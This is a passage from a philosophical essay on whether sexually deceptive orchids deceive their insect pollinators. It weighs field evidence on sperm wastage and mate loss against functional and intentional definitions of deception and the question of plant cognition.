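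Another account places the error in the male's response. The function of his mating behaviour is to fertilise females, and the orchid copies the normal trigger for that behaviour, setting it off where it cannot serve its function. This account still involves a copy, a function and a kind of mistake, but it assumes nothing about representation. It also makes deception much more common. Under this looser definition, vaccinia virus deceives healthy cells, because it carries on its surface a lipid that normally marks dying cells, and healthy cells engulf it as they would the remains of a dead cell.

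Some people will call the orchid deceptive whatever goes on inside the male insect. Others will think this stretches the word too far unless the male represents something, and the case that he does is better for the bees that visit *Ophrys* than for the wasps that visit *Cryptostylis*.

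## What the insect loses, and whether deception needs a loser

Even if the male does get something wrong at the flower, many biologists and some philosophers would say that he must also lose by it to count as deceived. Skyrms's definition of deception includes this requirement. The sender must systematically misinform the receiver, and the sender must do better, and the receiver worse, than if the receiver knew the truth.

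Biologists measure gains and losses in offspring. If deception requires a loss, a male that lands on a flower must do worse than one that knew it was a flower and flew on. By that standard almost any visit is a loss, because a bee that spends six seconds on a labellum could have spent them searching for a female. A male may also lose by living where orchids grow, even if he never lands on one.

Most research on the subject concerns whether orchids noticeably reduce the insects' reproduction, which is a harder question than how many seconds they lose. Some other deceptive plants clearly do reduce it. The trap flowers of *Arisaema*, which are not orchids, kill the fungus gnats that pollinate them. *When is lethal deceptive pollination maintained?* contrasts these with most deceptive trap flowers, which let their visitors go and may only waste their time. Pollinators also sometimes die trapped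 in sexually deceptive orchids, according to Lehtonen and Whitehead's *Sexual deception* (2014), but the usual harm is much smaller and harder to measure.

### Females near the orchids

The first good evidence of harm came from *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* and its pollinator, the wasp *Neozeleboria cryptoides*. In *How an orchid harms its pollinator* (2002), Wong and Schiestl found in field experiments that male wasps could not tell the orchid's scent from a female's, but learned to avoid areas where the orchids were.

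The deception is bad for any female insect in the same area. Wong and Schiestl compared females on their own with females near orchids. Fewer males approached the females near orchids, and none tried to mate with them. Females in a large patch of orchids also attracted fewer males than females in a small one.

The avoidance sets in quickly. Whitehead and Peakall put out synthetic pheromone for the same wasp in trials of 4 and 60 minutes, and visits fell steeply after the first minute and stayed low. A female that starts releasing her scent a few minutes after males have visited nearby flowers may therefore fail to attract them.

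Female wasps have no wings, but they may be able to limit the harm from orchids by walking away. Wong, Salzmann and Schiestl reported in 2004 that a female's scent attracts more males the farther she is from an orchid patch. The experiment did not show that females walk away, but if they do, the absence of mating attempts near orchids exaggerates how much the orchids harm them over a lifetime.

The clearest harm in this case falls on the female, who may not mate at all if males avoid the patch. Those males lose any chance of mating with her, but they can look elsewhere. This is awkward for a definition of deception that requires harm to the receiver, because the flower copies the female without misleading her.

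Males can also lose matings directly. Lehtonen and Whitehead cite reports of males that preferred the mimic to real females, and of males that broke off mating to inspect a mimic. A *Chiloglottis* flower can have up to a hundred times as much scent as a female, which makes it a strong competitor for males' attention.

### Sperm left on the flower

A male that tries to mate with a flower may also waste sperm. Naturalists had seen male orchid dupe wasps ejaculate on *Cryptostylis* flowers as early as the 1920s, but biologists went on treating the harm to deceived insects as negligible. Gaskett, Winnick and Herberstein (2008) challenged this view in *Orchid sexual deceit provokes ejaculation*, reporting that the wasps frequently ejaculate on the flowers and lose thousands of sperm.

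Whether losing thousands of sperm is serious depends on how many a male has. Brunton Martin, O'Hanlon and Gaskett (2020) counted them in *Orchid sexual deceit affects pollinator sperm transfer*. The trials took place at six sites and used the orchid *Cryptostylis subulata*, according to the University of Auckland's *Sexually deceptive orchids and a duped wasp* (2020).

In *Sexually deceptive orchids elicit sperm wastage*, Brunton Martin describes letting some males mate with an orchid flower and preventing others. She kept the flower in a small mesh tent, because otherwise several males would arrive at once and she could not tell whose sperm was whose. She then caught the males, dissected out their sperm-storing organs, and counted the sperm under a microscope, along with any left on the flower. She did this at sites where the orchids grow wild and at sites without them.

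A male had about 50,000 sperm on average and left about 10% of them on the flower. Males that had mated with a flower had significantly fewer sperm than males that had not. If a male lost a tenth of his remaining sperm on each flower, seven flowers would use up about half of his supply.

It is unclear how long the shortage lasts. Brunton Martin and colleagues say only that males may become temporarily short of sperm. Males of many parasitoid wasps, whose larvae feed on other insects, produce a limited amount of sperm in a lifetime, and those that can make more usually do so slowly. A shortage can also harm females. In many of these species, a female mates only once and cannot tell whether the male has any sperm left, so mating with a depleted male may leave her without enough for the rest of her life.

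Males from sites with orchids left significantly less sperm on the flower than males from sites without them. They seem to have had about as much sperm stored, so they had not run out. Brunton Martin and colleagues suggest that these males may have learned to be wary of orchids, or that the population may have evolved to avoid running short of sperm. Alternatively, males may mistake the orchids for a large supply of females and leave less sperm on each.

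These explanations differ on how deceived the male is. A wary male has partly detected the deception, whereas a male that rations his sperm because he mistakes many orchids for females is more thoroughly deceived than one that meets a single orchid. Measuring how much sperm males from the two kinds of site give to real females would help distinguish the explanations. A male that is wary of orchids should give a female the full amount, but a male that thinks females are plentiful should give her less too. With only six sites, the difference could also be due to something else about the sites.

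### Whether the orchid gains from the sperm

Gaskett and colleagues found that the orchid species that provoke ejaculation have the highest pollination success. *Cryptostylis* flowers have a pollination rate of about 70%, compared with averages of 13 to 39% for other sexually deceptive orchids in Australia. Males that ejaculate may be better pollinators, but these rates alone don't establish that.

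Weinstein and colleagues give reasons for doubt. In 16 populations of *Cryptostylis ovata*, which also provokes ejaculation, they found that flowers set fruit at a rate comparable with that of other sexually deceptive orchids. Across such orchids in general, how often visitors touched the column did not correlate with how often they tried to mate or with the pollination rate. On *C. ovata*, they saw wasps remove and deposit pollen both with and without trying to mate.

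The male's biggest loss, his sperm, probably does nothing for the orchid. Ejaculation may be a side effect of the flower imitating a female well enough to get him into position to pollinate it.

The number of known cases of insects losing sperm to orchids depends partly on what counts as proof. In 2016, Weinstein and colleagues counted two documented cases, *Cryptostylis* and *Lepanthes*. The evidence for *Lepanthes*, which fungus gnats pollinate, was a putative spermatophore, or packet of sperm, on the flowers of one species, *Lepanthes glicensteinii*. In 2021, biologists reported beetle sperm on the labellum of the South African orchid *Disa forficaria*. There are therefore two cases with identified sperm, *Cryptostylis* and *Disa*, and a third if the putative spermatophore is accepted. Spermatophores are hard to detect on flowers, so there may well be more cases.

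Most sexually deceived males probably lose much less. Paulus says that males do not usually transfer sperm when they try to mate with an *Ophrys* flower. These bees lose some time and energy, and perhaps the chance to mate with a female that another male reaches first.

### Why males have not become harder to fool

If males father fewer offspring because of orchids, selection should favour males that can tell flowers from females. That would in turn favour orchids that mimic females better, and so on. Biologists call this an arms race, and Wong and Schiestl thought their results pointed to one. There is good evidence that orchids evolve in response to insects, but so far none that insects evolve in response to sexually deceptive orchids. The smaller deposits of sperm at orchid sites might be an evolved response, but each male might equally be adjusting the amount himself.

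The insect's loss may be too small on average to matter, especially if much of the insect's range contains no orchids. Lehtonen and Whitehead offer another explanation, which works even when the loss is large. A searching male can mistakenly court a flower or reject a real female because she does not smell quite right, and the second mistake generally does him more harm. Becoming choosier makes the first mistake rarer but the second more common.

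Their mathematical model gives each male a limit on how far a scent can differ from the average female's before he rejects it. His success is the number of matings he gets for the time and energy he spends:

success = *p*(1 − *α*) / *R*

Here *α* is the proportion of orchids among the orchids and females a male meets, *p* is the probability that he accepts a female he meets, and *R* is what he loses in an average encounter, on a scale where he loses 1 in a real mating.

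Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a male's encounters are with females and half with orchids that copy their scent perfectly. A real mating takes one unit of effort, courting a flower takes 0.5, and turning away takes 0.1. A male that accepts everything uses 0.75 units per encounter on average and gets 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67, matings per unit of effort. A choosier male that rejects half the females also rejects half the orchids, because they smell the same to him. He uses only 0.425 units per encounter, but his success drops to 0.25/0.425, or about 0.59. When the copy is perfect, choosiness never raises a male's success in this model, however much effort a flower takes, because he rejects the same share of females as of flowers.

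In Lehtonen and Whitehead's model, both the mimic's accuracy and the male's choosiness evolve, starting from imperfect mimics. Across a wide range of fitness penalties, the result was accurate mimics and males that rejected few females. The number of mimics affected how choosy males became along the way, but not the outcome. Mimicry failed to evolve when producing it greatly reduced the mimic's fitness and being fooled also greatly reduced the male's. Scents probably take few resources to make, which may be why so many sexual deceivers use them. Males in the model can only become more or less choosy about a scent, whereas real wasps also learn to avoid places, which lets them avoid some orchids without becoming choosier about females elsewhere.

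### Mothers that have only sons

An orchid that used up enough of its pollinator's sperm could in principle drive the insect to local extinction, and itself with it. Gaskett and colleagues suggested that the insects are protected by the way their sex is determined. Nearly all the pollinators of sexually deceptive orchids are solitary wasps and bees, whose fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons, a system called haplodiploidy. A female that gets no sperm can still reproduce, though she has only sons. In most insects without this system, an unmated female has no offspring.

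If the orchids leave some females unmated one year, their sons should add to the number of males the next, so the orchids would be helping to produce their own pollinators. Some of these males will visit flowers, while others will find females and father daughters.

A population model published in 2021 supports this reasoning. It compared haplodiploid insects with otherwise similar insects whose females need sperm to reproduce. The haplodiploid population stayed larger and survived at orchid densities that wiped out the other population. This difference arises only if the orchids take enough sperm to leave some females unmated, and the model cannot establish whether they do.

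A second test that year used museum specimens and records from the public. If the hypothesis is right, the orchid dupe wasp should have a higher proportion of males where *Cryptostylis* grows. The proportion was indeed significantly higher at sites with the orchids than at sites without them, and also higher than in a related wasp that lives in the same areas but does not visit the orchids.

Museum records are a rough guide to a sex ratio, because people do not collect or photograph wasps at random. Orchids attract male wasps to places where orchid enthusiasts are likely to see them, so males could be overrepresented in records from those sites. Comparison with the related wasp helps to rule out general differences between sites, but it cannot correct for this bias, because the orchids do not attract that wasp. Plentiful males could also be the reason *Cryptostylis* does well at a site, rather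 than a result of the orchid's presence. Field counts of live wasps would be better evidence.

In one handbook of orchid pollination, about 90% of sexually deceptive orchids have haplodiploid pollinators, compared with about half of orchids that offer food or pretend to. But all wasps, bees and ants inherited haplodiploidy from one common ancestor, so these pollinators are not independent cases. Orchids may exploit wasps and bees for some other reason, such as the way their males search for females by scent. Some sexually deceptive orchids deceive beetles and fungus gnats, which are not haplodiploid, so sexual deception does not require haplodiploidy.

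Even if the hypothesis is right, haplodiploidy did not evolve as a defence against orchids. The orchid dupe wasp's family had it more than 200 million years ago, long before any orchid is likely to have practised sexual deception. Haplodiploidy may save the population, but the deceived male still wastes his sperm, and a female with only sons in a population that already has too many males will probably have fewer grandchildren than one that could also have daughters.

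### A flower that cost its visitors nothing

A male *Ophrys* pollinator might smell a flower late in the season, when every female in the area has already mated. If he lands, tries to mate, and carries off the pollinia, he loses nothing, because he could have done nothing better with the time. A week earlier, the same flower might have caused another male to miss a mating.

If deception requires a loss on each occasion, the flower deceived the first male but not the second, although it did the same thing to both. A defender could reply that the loss only has to occur on average, but then whether *Ophrys* deceives bees depends on how many females are nearby and how fast the males' rivals fly. Almost everyone who calls these flowers deceptive does so without first checking those figures.

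The requirement that the deceived party lose something does serve a purpose in Skyrms's definition, because that definition counts even a real female's scent as misinforming the male. Without the requirement, she might count as deceiving him when she attracts him to a mating that benefits them both. Artiga and Paternotte do not need it, because on their account the male's state is true when a female causes it.

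A second argument for requiring harm is that harm makes deception interesting to biologists. Receivers that lose nothing are under no pressure to resist, so there is no arms race and no puzzle about why they keep responding. This is a good reason to study harmful deception, but harmless deception can still be deception, just as a cold is still a disease even though deadly diseases matter more.

Jonathan Birch argues in *Altruistic Deception* (2019) that a definition of deception should allow for deceiving others for their own good, as people do when they tell white lies. His animal example is the pied babbler, an African bird whose young learn to come to the purring call that adults give when they bring food. After an alarm, adults sometimes purr when they have no food, and the young benefit from being misled because they follow the adults away from the predator.

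Birch proposes that deception is a form of exploitation, but exploitation in his sense need not harm anyone. Roughly, the sender gets the receiver to do something that would benefit it in a different kind of situation, and the receiver does it only because the signal makes that situation seem more likely. The babbler's call fits this description because approaching it normally benefits the receiver when there is food. The orchid's scent fits too, because trying to mate benefits the insect when there is a female.

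Harm is not enough for deception either. The Amazon molly is an all-female fish that mates with males of other species and discards their genes, so the males gain no offspring. But the species began as a hybrid, and Lehtonen and Whitehead point out that it may have inherited its resemblance to the females those males are looking for, rather than evolved it as a copy. If so, the males lose a great deal, but the molly is not a deceiver in Artiga and Paternotte's sense. The hybrid *Ophrys* whose scent happens to attract *Andrena vaga* is a similar case.

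Skyrms's condition that the sender must gain needs a similar correction. A flower gains nothing if it loads pollinia onto a male that never visits another flower, yet it has deceived him as much as if he had delivered the pollen. The selected-effect theory instead requires that misleading males helped the flower's ancestors to reproduce. In a human white lie, the speaker's intention can take the place of this history, and the speaker need not gain.

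A benefit to the receiver can matter, though, if it is large and regular enough. For example, the spider orchid *Caladenia robinsonii* has sugar on its labellum. *Sexual attraction with pollination during feeding behaviour* reports that, of 40 feeding wasps, 17 only fed and 12 tried to mate before feeding. A wasp that tries to mate and then gets a meal may leave better off than he arrived, but he was still deceived, because there was no female.

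Suppose the sugar became so valuable that males which followed the scent to orchids left more offspring because of it. Selection would then maintain their response partly for the food it brings. On theories that tie a state's content to what maintains the response, the male's state would gradually come to be about flowers with sugar as well as females. At some point the scent would no longer mislead him, even if its chemistry had not changed.

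## Whether a deceiver needs a mind

The case for deception without a mind comes down to a short argument:

1. The scent and shape of an orchid such as *Ophrys sphegodes* have the function of putting male insects into a false state, and they often do so.
2. Anything that has this function, and performs it, deceives.
3. The orchid has no cognition.

If all three premises are true, something without cognition deceives, so deception requires no cognition in the sender. One clear case is enough to show this, even if every other deceiver has a mind.

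The words "and performs it" are included because "deceive", like "win" or "cure", implies success, so a flower that no male visits deceives nobody.

The first premise rests on the evidence about genes and altered scents, and on the less certain claim that the male is in a state that can be false. Someone who thinks the male only performs a series of triggered movements will reject this premise. Defenders of the intentional account can accept all of the biology, but they reject the second premise.

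### Deceiving on purpose

The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "deceive" as causing someone to believe what is false. Many philosophers find this too broad, as James Mahon explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*. A white object in coloured light can cause a false belief about its colour, and people can cause false beliefs without meaning to. In one of Mahon's examples, Steffi tells Paul about Friday's talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, so Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. By the dictionary's definition, she has deceived him. Many philosophers would say that she has only misled him, and that deceiving someone means intentionally causing a belief that one knows or believes to be false.

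Philosophers have adjusted this definition in several ways, and two of the adjustments bring it closer to the orchid. One concerns what the deceiver believes. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Thomas Carson would count this as deception, so on his definition a deceiver need not believe the opposite of what the victim ends up believing. The other adjustment concerns the means. Mahon has argued that the victim must acquire the false belief from evidence that the deceiver supplies. Someone who writes a fraudulent book about vampires in England deceives a reader who believes it, but a surgeon who produces the same belief by operating on the reader's brain does not. (He later softened on this. Reviewing Carson's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying and Deception*, he allowed that the surgery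 should at least be a candidate.)

The orchid comes close to meeting these conditions. It gives the male something like evidence, a scent that elsewhere comes from a female, and he ends up in a false state, though perhaps not a false belief. The flower has no opinion about whether a female is there, but Michael had no opinion about the bridge either, so the only condition missing on the sender's side is a purpose.

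There are good reasons to think purpose is essential to deception. It separates deceiving from blundering, since a deceiver has achieved an aim and Steffi has not. It explains why the victim hears this particular falsehood. It also matters for ethics. Carson holds that the morally important feature of deception is that it involves "intentionally causing others to have false beliefs". If he is right, a definition that leaves out intention leaves out the reason most people care about deception.

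On this view, biologists use "deceive" in an extended sense, as a short way of saying that the flower looks as if someone had designed it to fool a bee. Biologists also say that a plant "invests" in its seeds, which doesn't show that literal investing requires no understanding of money, so their use of "deceive" doesn't show that literal deception requires no mind.

Some writers on human deception don't require intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ends its list of definitions with that of Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, who in 1977 allowed for unintentional deception. They also counted cases in which one person merely lets another go on believing something false, or keeps him from learning something true. Their definition does little to support calling the orchid a deceiver, because it was written for people and their beliefs and is so broad that it counts honest misunderstandings,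 like the one between Steffi and Paul, as deception. It also gives no weight to function, so the hybrid *Ophrys* that attracts *Andrena vaga* by accident would be as much a deceiver as its parents.

The second premise therefore needs a defence that keeps accidents out without appealing to intention.

### One account for flowers, monkeys and people

Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, offers such a defence. He agrees that nobody deceives by mistake or by accident, using the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between the two. A man who sets out to shoot his own donkey shoots his neighbour's by mistake if he takes it for his own, and by accident if his own moves as he fires and the bullet hits the neighbour's. Likewise, someone who sincerely says that Sydney is the capital of Australia misleads by mistake, and someone who sends a sad face instead of a smiling one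 because their thumb slipped misleads by accident.

Krstić rules these cases out by appealing to function. On this view, a behaviour or trait deceives if its function is to mislead and it does mislead. Lies and the scents of these orchids have that function, but sincere reports do not, even when they mislead.

In *Deception* (2017), Artiga and Paternotte defined deceptive states, mainly with biology in mind, as those whose function is to cause misinformation. They intend their later account of deception as mimicry to cover all kinds of deception. Krstić extends the approach to people who mislead others, or themselves, without intending to.

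He separates a behaviour's function from its result. When a Western hognose snake cannot scare off a predator by acting aggressively, it convulses, rolls onto its back and lies with its mouth open and tongue hanging out. The function of this display is to mislead, and the result is that the predator leaves. The result explains why the snake has a behaviour with that function. For the orchid, the function would be to mislead the male, and the result would be the transfer of pollen.

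This neatly answers the objection that the flower's scent is only for moving pollen. But Krstić draws the line there because he holds that a trait's function is always its nearest effect. The heart's function, he says, is to beat, and the circulation of blood is a result. He notes that Artiga and two co-authors reject this restriction. Applied strictly, it is a problem for the orchid case, because the nearest effect of a scent is to stimulate cells in the male's antenna, and his error comes later. The second premise is safer without the restriction. A trait can have a chain of functions, each leading to the next, as in Neander's example of the antelopes' blood, and misleading the male can be one of them.

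Krstić's human example is the women of Renaissance Venice who dilated their pupils with an extract of the plant belladonna, because large pupils looked beautiful. Modern studies have found that people's pupils dilate most when they look at someone who arouses them sexually. Krstić infers that large pupils attract because they make the woman seem sexually receptive. The women could not have known this, but they intended to look beautiful and succeeded by misleading people. He compares them to the female *Photuris* firefly, who gets food by flashing but has no idea that her flash works by misleading a male of another species.

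If this is deception, the intentional account is wrong even about people. But the example is not very strong, because it assumes that viewers took large pupils to mean something. If they just liked large pupils, as people like blue eyes, nobody was misled, and the women were doing what a showy flower does when it exploits a bee's taste for bright colours. An opponent could also accept Krstić's whole explanation and conclude that the pupils were misleading but the women deceived nobody. Many people would naturally put it that way. The example does show that a person can be in the firefly's position, but whether the firefly deceives is itself in dispute.

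Self-deception provides a better argument. Krstić imagines a friend who keeps bragging that he is great at his job, although he often fails at it. If he is deceiving himself on purpose, he must believe as the deceiver that he is bad at the job and as the victim that he is good at it. He must also keep his plan secret from himself. Some philosophers have tried to avoid this paradox by dividing the mind into parts, one of which deceives another. Others, including Alfred Mele, say that the self-deceiver has no plan and only misreads the evidence because he wants something to be true. Krstić thinks that makes self-deception a mistake, and therefore not a kind of deception.

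On Krstić's own account, the friend blames his boss for his own failures because this relieves his distress. Blaming his boss relieves the distress by misleading him about his abilities, and misleading him is its function in this context. He may know that he feels better without knowing why, and none of this is paradoxical.

The definition suits snakes and flowers and can also make sense of self-deception, which counts in its favour. But the evidence that self-deception has the function of misleading is much thinner than the evidence for *Ophrys*, where researchers changed the alkenes and counted fewer visits. Psychologists would have to show that the friend's habit of blaming others persists because it misleads him. The habit might instead be a careless way of thinking that happens to be comforting. One could also say that self-deception need not be literal deception, just as a self-made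 man did not literally make himself. Krstić replies that the burden of proof lies with anyone who denies that it is deception, but names are an unreliable guide, so the burden is not very heavy.

### One concept or two

Lightning can kill a man but cannot murder him. The dispute over the second premise is partly about which of these verbs "deceive" resembles. If it is like "murder", a purpose is part of its meaning, and to say that an orchid deceives is to speak figuratively. If it is more like "kill", deceiving on purpose is one way of deceiving among others. (The comparison is not exact, since lightning has no function and can kill by accident.)

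A third possibility is that "deception" names two concepts. Moral philosophers and lawyers use one that requires an intention, and biologists use one that requires a function. If so, the argument succeeds if the word has the biologists' sense throughout and fails if it has the other, and the two sides have been answering different questions.

Ordinary usage gives some evidence that "deceive" has at least closely related meanings when applied to orchids and to swindlers. When a word has two unrelated meanings, a sentence that uses both at once sounds like a joke, such as "The bank was muddy and charged high interest". "Orchids and swindlers both deceive their visitors" does not sound like that. But this test cannot distinguish a single general meaning from a familiar figurative one, since "The temperature and the balloon both rose" also sounds almost normal. According to Notre Dame Philosophical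 Reviews, Carson accepts that no definition of deception can fit everyone's intuitions about every case.

A more useful question is whether findings about one kind of deception apply to the other. A whale belongs with cows rather than sharks because of everything else it shares with cows, regardless of what sailors used to call it. If orchids and swindlers had nothing in common except that observers compare them, biologists would be using "deception" as a metaphor, and studying one would not help us understand the other.

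Forged coins and the orchid's scent deceive in similar ways, which can be explained without referring to what the sender has in mind. A forged coin passes because most coins are genuine, and the orchid's scent works because female insects still produce the same scent. Each copy should become less effective as fakes become more common relative to originals, unless the receiver has too much to lose by rejecting a genuine one. Both copies exploit a habit that generally serves the receiver well, and both exist partly because receivers mistake them for the original.

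Some deceptive behavior can be explained only by referring to the deceiver's mind. A swindler keeps his story consistent, drops it when it stops working, can be talked out of it, and may confess. An orchid does none of this, and anyone who expected it to would be misled by the word "deception". Deception that involves a mind is therefore a narrower kind that deserves separate study, and it is usually the kind that matters when judging people.

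Deception is better understood as a broad kind that includes intentional deception, with the sender's purpose as one possible source of the function of misleading. The broader kind is still literally deception, just as a murderer and a mushroom can both literally poison someone. Only the murderer commits a crime, but the doctor treats the same condition. A philosopher may still reserve the word "deceive" for what people do on purpose. He will then need another word for what the orchid does, and much of what he says about that will also be true of lies. The second premise would be false as he uses the word, but a thing without a purpose would still have the function of misleading.

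### The flower, the plant or the lineage

The third premise is about "the orchid", which could mean the flower, the whole plant or its lineage. We don't have to choose between these under the functional account. In Artiga and Paternotte's original definition, as Krstić presents it, the deceptive thing is a state of the world, such as a flower's having a certain scent, though the verb "deceive" still needs a subject.

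Either the flower or the plant can be called the deceiver, just as we can say that a stomach digests food or that its owner does. The male meets the flower, and the plant grows the flower and gets the offspring. The lineage is a worse candidate because it has no scent and males don't land on it, even though selection gave the scent its function over many generations.

A forged banknote makes a better objection. The note's function is to mislead a shopkeeper, and it does, but the forger is the one who deceives him. If the flower is like the banknote, the deceiver would have to be whoever is behind the flower, and the only thing behind it is natural selection, which is not an agent. Perhaps, then, the flower's deception has no deceiver.

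The plant is more like the forger than the banknote in this comparison, because it does most of what a forger does. It makes its own copy of the female's scent, releases it where males are flying, and benefits from their mistake, whereas a banknote is made by someone else and gains nothing from passing as genuine. The plant lacks the forger's purpose, but whether that matters was the question about the second premise. Even if we say there is deception without a deceiver, the conclusion is hardly weaker, because the source of the deception still needs no mind.

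The third premise is also harder to defend if the deceiver is the plant, since a whole plant responds to far more of its surroundings than a petal does.

### No nervous system and no cognition

Plants have no neurons or brain, but this rules out cognition only if cognition requires neurons by definition. Defining it that way would settle the question without giving a reason to accept the answer.

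Orchids do regulate their scent. Florian Schiestl and Manfred Ayasse reported in 2001 that the scent of *Ophrys sphegodes* changes after pollination, and suggested that the change steers male bees towards unpollinated flowers on the same plant. The plant is responding to an event that affects its reproduction, in a way that changes the males' behaviour to its advantage.

The scent of *Chiloglottis* depends on the environment in another way. The flowers need UVB, a shorter-wavelength ultraviolet light, to make their chiloglottones. Bohman, Flematti and colleagues call this unexpected in *Pollination by sexual deception*, because no other specialised plant compound (one made for purposes such as defence or attraction rather than basic growth) was known to depend on UVB. The light might drive one step of the chemistry directly, as heat bakes a cake, in which case the plant may not be regulating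 production at all. Or the plant might detect the light and switch on production in response, which would be a simple use of information. The dependence on light does not show which of these is happening.

Neither example is strong evidence of cognition, because a thermostat also changes its output in response to an event. Those who think plants have cognition rely on more flexible behaviour.

The modern dispute began in 2006, when a group of biologists proposed a field called "plant neurobiology" to study how plants process information. In a letter the next year, *Plant neurobiology: no brain, no gain?*, 36 plant scientists objected that plants have nothing like neurons, synapses or a brain. Since then the argument has focused more on what plants can do. Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported in 2014 that *Mimosa pudica*, which folds its leaves when disturbed, stopped folding them after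 repeated harmless drops and still kept them open when dropped about a month later. In 2016 they reported that pea seedlings had learned to associate the breeze from a fan with light, and grew towards where the breeze indicated that light would appear.

The second result would be more impressive, because it involves learning that one thing predicts another. But Kasey Markel found no sign of learning when he repeated the experiment with more plants (*Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, 2020). Gagliano and colleagues disputed whether he had reproduced their conditions closely enough. The original result is weak evidence until another laboratory reproduces it.

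Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo argued in *Consciousness and cognition in plants* (2022) that the evidence as a whole favours at least a minimal kind of plant cognition. Andre Kessler and Michael Mueller made a similar argument in *Induced resistance to herbivory and the intelligent plant* (2024). They define intelligence as using information from the environment to solve problems in pursuit of a goal, and point out that goldenrod responds differently to being eaten depending on whether it detects neighbouring plants. Lincoln Taiz and colleagues argued in *Plants neither possess nor require consciousness* (2019) that proponents of plant consciousness overlook how complex a brain has to be before it supports experience. Their argument concerns consciousness, however, and a plant could have some form of cognition without any experience.

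Much of this disagreement is about how to define cognition. If cognition means taking in information and adjusting behaviour in response, then plants and bacteria have it, and the third premise is false. If it requires inner states that represent absent things and that the organism can combine in new ways, nobody has shown that any plant has such states.

The argument does not require such a strong premise, only that whatever cognition the orchid has plays no part in misleading males. This is much easier to defend. A flower that has never had a visitor already has the right scent, and the blend depends on which genes for making alkenes are active in the labellum. There is no sign that a plant detects which bees are nearby or adjusts its blend when they ignore it.

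The same point applies to animals that have brains. Some moths have wing markings that look like eyes and frighten birds. The moth's brain did not design the markings, and they would have the same effect on a bird if the moth were asleep. The orchid is a clearer example because it has no brain whose contribution we would have to rule out.

A botanist could test the weaker premise by growing genetically identical *Ophrys* plants among different species of bee and comparing their scents. If each plant's scent became more like that of the local females within a season, the plant would be using information about its victims. The closest thing anyone has found is the change in scent after pollination, which depends on the arrival of pollen and not on anything about the male that brought it.

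### The victim still needs something like a mind

On the functional account, the sender needs no mental states, but the receiver must have a state that can be false. The account therefore still requires representation, but in the receiver rather than the sender. If nothing represented anything, there would be no deception, even if flowers still smelled like bees.

The dispute over plant cognition therefore matters more to whether plants can be deceived than to whether they can deceive. Šekrst (2022), in *Everybody Lies*, describes a bacterium that infects citrus plants and makes a molecule resembling a natriuretic peptide, one of the plant's own signalling molecules. Researchers think this lets the bacterium manipulate the plant's responses for its own benefit. On Artiga and Paternotte's account, the bacterium deceives the plant only if the plant has representational states in their broad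 sense. A sceptic about plant cognition can therefore consistently accept that orchids can deceive wasps while denying that orchids can be deceived.

### Levels of deception

Robert Mitchell proposed a way to classify deception in animals in 1986, and Šekrst extends it to the rest of the living world. On Mitchell's definition, deception occurs when a receiver registers something from a sender and responds in a way that suits its normal meaning, but that meaning is untrue and the sender can be described as benefiting. The sender doesn't need a mind. Mitchell distinguishes four levels of deception by what controls the sender's behaviour.

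| Level | What the deception depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sender's form, which it cannot help | An edible butterfly that looks like an inedible one |
| 2 | A fixed response to what another organism does | A newly moulted mantis shrimp that spreads its claws at an intruder it could not fight |
| 3 | What has worked before in the sender's own experience | A dog that limps because limping once got it petted |
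| 4 | What the sender takes the victim to believe, revised as the victim reacts | A person who changes a story when the listener looks doubtful |

Šekrst places sexually deceptive orchids at the first level, along with other plants and fungi. She finds examples of the second level among bacteria and fungi, and of the third and fourth levels only among animals.

Placing the orchid at the first level is slightly too simple, because the *Ophrys* scent changes after pollination. Both scents mislead males, the first by signalling an available female and the second by signalling a mated one, and the arrival of pollen determines which scent a male meets. This fits the second level's pattern of "do this if that happens". But Mitchell had in mind a sender that responds to the animal it is deceiving, whereas the flower responds to pollen, and the male misled by the new scent is usually a later visitor.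 It seems fair to put the orchid at the first level, with one trait that belongs near the second.

The boundary of Mitchell's third level is also unclear. He included the hypothesis that some birds evolved large song repertoires because these made a wood sound crowded and kept newcomers away. Šekrst remarks that this learning need not occur within a single individual. But if trial and error over many generations counts as learning, the orchid and every other mimic also belong at the third level, since the orchid's scent is what worked for its ancestors. The levels are useful only if learning means learning by the individual.

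Cognition can let a deceiver change its deception within its lifetime. A dog that fakes a limp for attention can try whining the same afternoon if the limp stops working. An orchid's lineage can produce a very good deception, but each plant is stuck with the one it inherited. If *Andrena nigroaenea* vanished from a valley, the *Ophrys sphegodes* plants there could not try the scent of another bee. Any switch would have to wait for a mutant or hybrid that happened to attract one.

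Cognition also lets a deceiver fit the deception to a particular victim. Šekrst describes two chimpanzees, Belle and Rock, in an experiment with hidden food. Whenever Belle uncovered the food, the dominant Rock raced over and took it all, so she began to approach it more slowly. An orchid cannot adjust in this way. Once a male has memorised a flower's pattern, that flower can no longer deceive him, but the species still can because another plant has a different pattern.

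The higher levels can be difficult to tell apart. A low-ranking vervet monkey called Kitui tended to give leopard alarms when a new male tried to join his group. The other monkeys fled into the trees, and the newcomer stayed out. Krstić says that Kitui seems to have intended to deceive. Šekrst uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's scale to discuss a similar false alarm from a vervet on the losing side of a fight. This monkey may have wanted the others to *believe* that there was a leopard, which requires a belief or desire about someone else's beliefs. Or he may only have wanted them to run, perhaps because a mistaken alarm had once made them do so.

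Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth, who described Kitui in *How Monkeys See the World* (1990), also saw him leave his tree and cross open ground towards the newcomer, still giving the alarm. A monkey who wanted others to believe there was a leopard nearby should have avoided walking in the open where they could see him. This suggests the third level more than the fourth, though one animal's behaviour on a few occasions cannot settle the question.

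On the functional account, Kitui's call is deceptive either way, so biologists can recognise deception without first working out what a monkey is thinking. But they can infer almost nothing about a sender's mind from its success at misleading, since an orchid misleads without having a mind. For evidence of a mind, they need to look at what the sender does when its usual method fails or the victim changes.

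### Why orchids are not liars

Someone who lies makes a statement that he believes to be false. Philosophers disagree about whether he must also intend to deceive, and those who say no have some good examples. Carson describes a witness who saw a murder but testifies that he did not, because he fears the murderer. Giving this testimony is enough to save his life, and he does not want the jury to believe it. Carson thinks the witness is still lying.

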